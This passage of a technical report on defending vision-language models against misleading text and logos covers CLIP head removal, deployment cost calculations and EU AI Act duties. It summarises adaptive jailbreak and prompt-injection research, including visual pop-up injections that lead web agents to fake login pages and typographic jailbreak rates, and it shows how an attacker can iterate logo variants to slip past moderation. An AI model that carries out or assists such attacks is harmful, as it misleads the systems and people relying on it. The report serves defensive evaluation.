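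The abstract also reports a loss of no more than 1% on clean pictures. That is true on average, but the largest CLIP model lost 3.3 points. To reduce this loss, Liu and colleagues added a gate that suppresses a head only when its output is unusually strong. For example, if a head's output normally has a strength of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the threshold is one standard deviation above normal, the gate suppresses the head at 13 but not at 11. The gate cut the largest model's loss to 0.4 points but also weakened the protection.

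### What each method needs and loses

The table compares five defences on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 pictures with misleading text, and on clean ImageNet-100 pictures. The figures are averages over five CLIP models.

| Method | What the operator needs | Accuracy on attacked pictures | Change on clean pictures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 55.1% | – |
| Defense-Prefix | Labelled pictures and training | 63.6% | −0.1 |
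| Dyslexify | Labelled pictures to test each head | 66.1% | −0.3 |
| Training-free localisation | 1,280 unlabelled pictures with added text | 71.7% | −0.5 |
| Label-free localisation | Unlabelled pictures and training of sparse networks | 69.9% | −1.0 |
| Label-free localisation with gate | The same, plus attacked pictures with labels to set the threshold | 67.7% | −0.2 |

Liu and colleagues produced all of these figures, including those for the competing methods. Hufe and colleagues reached 68.5% for Dyslexify on the same set with more data, so part of its disadvantage comes from the test conditions. The extra training in the label-free method seems to add little protection, since the faster method did slightly better without it. That training may be more useful to researchers who want to know what each head represents.

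In CLIP, it matters which heads are removed. Liu and colleagues removed 20 random sets of heads from each model, each set as large as the selected one. On average, this changed accuracy on attacked pictures by between −5.1 and +7.9 points and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 3.9 to 11.6 points. Removing the selected heads gave a larger improvement than removing the best random set for every model, though by only 0.2 points for the largest.

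Clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 is a poor measure of the overall harm to a model, because the dataset tests object recognition and rarely requires reading. Neither study by Liu and colleagues measured how much reading ability their models lost. Since their methods suppress the same kind of head as Dyslexify, and on average do more to stop misleading words, they could plausibly reduce reading ability as much or more.

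None of the head-removal studies tested an attacker who adapts to the defence. Hufe and colleagues argue that such a test is not feasible, because an attacker cannot use gradients to optimise written words. But an attacker could search through fonts, sizes and positions without gradients, as SLANT did with logos. Liu and colleagues list heavily distorted letters, handwriting and very faint text as plausible ways around their defence.

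### Little protection for generative models

These gains are smaller in models that generate answers. Dyslexify protects only the class token, but LLaVA and similar models also pass the vectors of individual patches to the language model, so text in the image can still reach the language model through the patches. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

Liu and colleagues adapted their methods by switching off the selected heads' output for every patch. The training-free method improved the accuracy of seven generative VLMs from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families by only 0.01 to 1.73 percentage points on questions about pictures with misleading text. Gemma 3 12B, for example, rose from 48.24% to 49.78%.

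These small gains may not come from choosing the right heads to remove. In Gemma 3 12B, Liu and colleagues compared removing the heads selected by the label-free method with removing one random set of the same size. Removing the random set worked about equally well on the easy and medium questions. On the hard questions, removing the selected heads gave 28 more correct answers out of 3,166, a difference of 0.9 percentage points. Operators of generative VLMs therefore have little reason to expect much from these methods, even against the written words they were designed to counter.

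### Would losing the ability to read weaken textless symbols?

A CLIP model that cannot read might also be less affected by logos, if it processes logos and written words in the same way. This is an inference, because Hufe et al. and Liu et al. tested written words rather than logos.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who varied what they added to the edges of pictures. Scrambled characters led to almost the same ranking of heads as real words, so the heads respond to the look of writing even when it is unreadable. For a large CLIP model, plain rectangles and textures worked much less well for identifying the heads worth removing. For a small one, a plain rectangle worked about as well as real words, which suggests that some of its "text" heads respond to anything added at the edge.

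Removing text heads from a large model would therefore probably work best against logos that look like writing, such as the M-shaped golden arches. A logo of a prancing horse or a kangaroo is more likely to be processed by the heads that recognise objects, which the defence deliberately keeps. In a small model, the defence might also work against other graphics, especially near the edges of a picture.

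Another reason to expect textless links to survive is that the neurons Goh and colleagues found respond to drawings as well as words. If the heads that transmit the word were removed, a drawing could still activate the same neuron.

The defence could make some errors more likely for logos that combine an emblem with lettering. For example, a counterfeit shoe might have three stripes and the name "Adibas". The misspelling is evidence that Adidas didn't make the shoe, but a model that has lost much of its ability to read must rely mainly on the stripes, which suggest Adidas.

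Hufe and colleagues have released their altered CLIP models, so a direct test would take little work. A researcher could paste the same textless logos onto the same pictures and compare the original models with the altered ones. If the logos still changed as many answers, while written words changed far fewer, the two kinds of association would have to rely on largely different parts of the encoder.

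### Changing what the model learns

All of these methods are meant to repair a finished model. Changing the training data could prevent some associations from forming, but filtering out poor image-caption pairs, the most familiar way to improve web data, is badly suited to logos. Filters usually keep a pair if the caption matches the picture. A photograph of the golden arches with "McDonald's" in the caption matches well, so even a stricter filter will probably keep it. This helps explain why DataComp's more careful filtering made models only slightly more robust to web artifacts.

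Filtering is no better suited to spurious correlations. If a logo appears in many pictures of traffic lights, each picture may still have an accurate caption. A filter that judges one picture at a time cannot detect that the logo and the traffic lights occur together too often across the collection.

Removing every picture with a logo from the training data would break both kinds of link, but the model would lose much of its ability to recognise brands. It would also lose many pictures from which it learns about shops, vehicles and packaging.

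Better captions might let CLIP keep its knowledge of logos without letting that knowledge distort other answers. A web caption for the café photograph might say only "coffee time", which trains CLIP to associate the logo with coffee. A fuller caption could say "a backpack on a café table, with a coffee chain's logo in the corner". This could teach CLIP to match the logo with the words about it and the backpack with "backpack". The remedy is plausible but untested, and CLIP might still rely on the logo to identify the picture because that is easier.

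For generative VLMs, the training data could pair each textless logo with two questions: "Which brand is this?", answered with the brand's name, and "What text is visible?", answered with "none". The data would also need logos with lettering, or the model might learn to answer "none" for every logo. A developer could try this by retraining only the projector and language model, which takes far less compute than training a new image encoder.

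Developers could also paste logos onto unrelated training pictures without changing the captions. Suppose a logo appears in 100 training pictures, and 90 of their captions mention coffee. Pasting the logo onto 900 more pictures with captions that don't mention coffee reduces the share that do from 90% to 9%, so the logo becomes a poor predictor of coffee. Doing this with many logos might teach the model to give less weight to logos in general, though it could also make the model worse at recognising brands.

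Li and colleagues are sceptical of such data augmentation and recommend changing the projector. But their evidence comes from showing blurred, rotated and otherwise distorted logos to models that were already trained. They did not train a model on altered pictures, so their results don't show whether different training data would have prevented the hallucinations.

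## Judging a defence before deployment

A defence that corrects most attacked pictures can still increase the total number of errors, because it can cause errors on untampered pictures, which are by far the majority in most systems. An operator therefore has to know how common attacks are, as well as how many the defence stops.

### How common attacks must be

If a service processes 100,000 images and 0.1% of them carry an attack that would succeed without a defence, the model gets 100 images wrong. For simplicity, this example assumes that it answers the other 99,900 correctly. A defence that recovers the right answer for 70% of the attacked images but makes 1% of the other answers wrong corrects 70 errors and causes 999 new ones.

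To break even, the defence would have to correct as many answers as it spoils. If p is the share of images with a successful attack, r is the recovery rate and h is the share of other answers that the defence spoils, this happens when

r × p = h × (1 − p), or p = h / (r + h)

In the example, p is 0.01/0.71, or about 1.4%. Attacks would have to be 14 times as common before the defence reduced the number of errors.

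This calculation treats both errors as equally bad. If a missed attack costs c times as much as a spoiled answer, the break-even rate becomes

p = h / (c × r + h)

With c = 100, the break-even attack rate is 0.01/70.01, or about 0.014%, which is one image in 7,000. At the original attack rate of 0.1%, the 70 corrections now make up for 7,000 spoiled answers, and the defence causes only 999. The same defence could therefore make a photo search worse but still be well worth using on a robot.

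Operators rarely know p. If p is 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 images has more than a one-in-three chance of containing no successful attack. The rate can also jump once people start sharing a logo that works. Operators can more easily calculate the break-even rate first, then judge whether p could plausibly exceed it.

The value of h has to come from clean pictures, but QuISE's published harm rate comes from attacked ones. Lu and colleagues found no spoiled answers when they tested three models on the same 3,002 clean pictures that required no reading. For any one model, that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.1%, which in the example could mean 100 spoiled answers against 70 corrected ones. The real number is probably much lower, because QuISE does not alter pictures that contain no text.

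On questions that require reading, Qwen2.5-VL lost about a fifth of its performance with QuISE. If that means a fifth of its answers became wrong, QuISE would prevent more errors than it caused only if attacks would otherwise succeed on more than 20% of the images.

An operator can reduce the damage by running a defence only on images that could contain an attack. If every attack needs a logo, and 10% of images contain one, a logo detector can pass just those 10,000 images to the defence. The defence still corrects 70 answers but spoils 99 instead of 999. However, any attack whose logo the detector misses will bypass the defence.

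A defence can also flag suspicious images for a person to review instead of changing the model's answer. If it flags 70% of the attacks and 1% of the other images, reviewers receive 1,069 images, of which about one in 15 is an attack. At two minutes each, the reviews take about 36 hours. If reviewers always decide correctly, reviewing is worthwhile when a missed attack costs more than about 15 times as much as a review.

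### Attackers who know the defence

The recovery rate depends on the attacker, but researchers usually measure it on a fixed set of attacks prepared without the defence in mind. Qraitem and colleagues, for example, tested cropping and masking on the logos that had worked best against undefended models. An attacker trying to get past masking would instead look for logos that the detector misses.

Suppose one logo changes 60% of answers on the undefended model, but the detector finds and masks it 90% of the time, so its success rate falls to 6%. A second logo changes only 35% of answers, but the detector finds it only 20% of the time, so its success rate falls only to 28%. A test set made up of the logos that work best on the undefended model would include the first and leave out the second. The operator would conclude that masking had cut the attack success rate from 60% to 6%, but an attacker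 who searched again with the defence in place would find the second logo and succeed 28% of the time.

An attacker can vary the symbol, its size and position, and the number of copies without knowing which defence is in place. On the imaginary platform that publishes low-scoring pictures immediately, users can see whether each upload gets past the defence and keep the variants that do. If each variant has a 2% chance of passing, and the chances are independent, an attacker who uploads 50 variants has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Real variants of one picture will often pass or fail together, so this figure is only a rough guide, but the attacker's success rate per upload can make a platform look much safer than it is. The share of prohibited pictures that get through within a realistic number of attempts is a more useful measure.

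The best evidence on how much it matters to adapt attacks to a defence comes from language models that process text. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks, which get a model to break its safety rules, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material the model processes. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

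Two prompt-based defences let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but more than 95% of adapted ones. For a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of four separate detectors still let through 71% of adapted attacks. Knowing how a defence worked helped attackers but was not always necessary. One defence runs the model a second time with a different task to expose planted instructions. An automated search beat it 76% of the time without being told how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

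Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, people collectively beat the defence every time, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. The comparison is uneven because hundreds of people have many more ideas to try than one program, but it does show that a defence that survives an automated search may still fail against people. The researchers deliberately gave attackers plenty of computing power, so the success rates show what is possible rather than what a typical attacker would achieve.

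*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap for some of the same defences. With the language model Qwen3-4B, defences that stopped most fixed attacks let through up to 50.0% of adaptive ones. The models and attack methods differ between studies, so an adaptive success rate can't be interpreted without a description of the attacker's effort.

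Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, extended this kind of test to images. They showed pop-ups to web agents, which click and type on websites for a user. The pop-ups' buttons led to a fake login page, a permission request or a harmful download. A language model rewrote each pop-up for up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defence. For agents that receive a list of the page's elements as well as a screenshot, rewriting raised the share of attacks that achieved their goal against SnapGuard, a screenshot-based detector, from 15.9% to 80.6%. Most of the other defences had already failed against the original pop-ups, so rewriting the pop-ups made little difference.

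The researchers then retrained another detector on their attack pages. Successful attacks fell from 87.0% to zero for the same kind of agent, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7%. For agents that see only screenshots, false alarms rose to 38.9%. Even if the retrained detector stopped every attack, and a false alarm did as much harm as a missed attack, its benefit would equal its harm only if 43% of pop-ups were attacks for the first kind of agent and 28% for the second. The drop to zero is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the detector was tested on the fixed pop-ups it had trained on. An attacker who adapted to the new detector might get past it.

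None of the defences against logos or misleading labels described earlier appears to have a published test of this kind. That includes cropping, masking, artifact-aware prompting, removing LoSA's logos, QuISE and removing CLIP's text-reading heads. Their published recovery rates are therefore best read as upper limits on how well they would protect against a determined attacker.

Research on defending CLIP against pixel noise has the same gap. *FPT-Noise* (2025) reports an average accuracy gain of 52.41% on attacked images, but the attackers had CLIP's weights and did not know about the defence. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) makes the same assumption and argues that it is realistic, since anyone can download the model but outsiders may not know what defence an operator has added. The assumption is reasonable for an attacker's first attempt, but much less so if the attacker can see the result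 and try again.

An operator can test a defence against logos by running SLANT's search on the complete system with the defence switched on, then trying the most successful logos on new pictures. Comparing the results with those from a search of the same size on the undefended system shows how much the defence helps. It is also worth asking a few people who know how the defence works to spend a day trying to beat it, as Nasr and colleagues recommend to anyone who proposes a defence.

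### Why each model needs its own test

A defence that works on one model may do little for another. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, a study from the networking company Cisco, turned 1,000 harmful requests into pictures of text and asked four VLMs to follow them. The table shows how often each model complied when the researchers left the picture alone or altered it:

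| Change to the picture | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
| Rotated by 30 degrees | 6.1% | 8.3% | 37.7% | 24.9% |
| Moderate blur | 5.5% | 14.9% | 73.5% | 38.3% |
| Heavy blur | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |

Rotation halved the rate of successful attacks on Mistral but made no difference on GPT-4o, so an operator who tested it only on Mistral might adopt a defence that doesn't work on another model. The paper describes Claude as less affected by rotation than Mistral, which is true in percentage points, but Claude's rate fell by a slightly larger proportion. Heavy blur stopped 96% of the attacks that had succeeded on Claude but only 42% of those on Qwen, and it would also make most legitimate text unreadable.

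Small differences in the table mean little. Balakrishnan and colleagues report what seems to be the same unaltered condition elsewhere in the paper, but there Qwen complied with 48.2% of the requests instead of 43.4%. An operator should run the same test several times before treating a gap of 5 points as real.

The study used written requests on a white background, and the researchers switched off the providers' own filters for the three commercial models. Its rates therefore don't measure how often a logo attack would succeed. But its conclusion that no single defence suits every model probably applies to symbols, because the effect of artifact-aware prompting also varies between models. When Lu and colleagues tried it on the same photographs of objects with misleading notes, InternVL3.5's accuracy rose from 78.7% to 89.4%, while LLaVA-OneVision's fell from 92.9% to 86.9%.

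### When to repeat the tests

After a model update, the operator should rerun the old test and also search again for logos that work as attacks, because the old test pictures contain only logos that worked on the old version. If a supplier can update a hosted model without notice, the operator should request a fixed version or run a small set of test pictures every week.

A change in a brand's public meaning does not alter a finished model, which keeps its old association until someone retrains it, but it may change the correct answer. If an extremist group adopts a clothing company's logo, for example, the logo may become relevant evidence for a moderator, and the operator has to revise the expected answers in the test. A model retrained later may have learned from news about the group and start to treat ordinary photographs of the clothing as suspicious, so the operator should then test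 innocent pictures with the logo as well as prohibited ones.

### What to test in each system

The choice of test follows from what the attacker wants and what the system does with the answer. The table gives a starting point for four uses:

| Use | Associations to keep | Most serious error | Main test | When to ask a person or require other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image moderation | Symbols that matter under the rules, such as a hate group's emblem | A prohibited picture passes as harmless | Add logos found by a search to prohibited pictures and count how many pass within a realistic number of uploads | Ask a reviewer if the score is near the threshold, or if masking a logo moves it across |
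| Text extraction | None in the transcription; the brand's name can go in a separate field | The system records text that is not there | Use textless and misspelt logos, with invented symbols for comparison | Check against OCR; ask a person if the readings differ and the text matters |
| Product auditing | Links from symbols to brand names | A counterfeit passes as genuine | Use logos with a part added, removed or misspelt, and unaltered logos for comparison | Require a serial number, supplier records or an inspection before calling a product genuine |
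| Robots | Safety symbols and the names of objects | The robot does something unsafe or irreversible | Place printed symbols in the robot's surroundings and vary the distance, angle and light | Confirm the object with another sensor; ask a person before an irreversible action |

A simple check for moderation is to mask the logo and score the picture again. Suppose the platform publishes pictures with a violation score below 0.5, and one scores 0.45 as uploaded but 0.60 with its logo masked. The logo may be hiding a violation, so the picture should go to a reviewer. If the logo is itself the violation, masking it will lower the score instead. Using the higher of the two scores covers both cases but produces more false alarms.

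For a robot about to pick up a sticker that says "cup", a depth sensor could show that the object is flat.

A second VLM may be a weak check on the first, because an attack that fools one may also fool the other. Pop-ups that Zhang, Zhong and colleagues adapted to a Qwen model also worked unchanged on two other models, with average success rates of 84% to 95% across two kinds of agent. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1%. But if the second check misses 90% of the attacks that the first one misses, 9% get through. Serial numbers, domain records and physical sensors are better second checks because a misleading symbol does not affect them.

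### The duty under EU law

European Union law will require some of this testing. Article 15 of the AI Act (given in full on the European Commission's *Article 15* page) requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it.

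High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which plausibly include cases where a logo misleads a model by accident. They must also resist outsiders who try to change their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. The required measures include, "where appropriate", protection against inputs designed to make a model err, such as a logo pasted onto a picture to change the model's output.

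The article sets no pass mark and does not mention adaptive attackers. It leaves the details partly to benchmarks and measurement methods that the Commission is to encourage. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

As of October 2026, Article 15 does not yet apply. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly before then to postpone it. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products already covered by EU safety rules. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter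 into force* confirms that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 15 is in Section 2.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use, so a VLM that helps to select job applicants may have to meet these requirements while the same model in a photo album does not. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), the amendment removes machinery, which can include robots, from the full high-risk regime and requires the Commission to add the corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery regulation instead.
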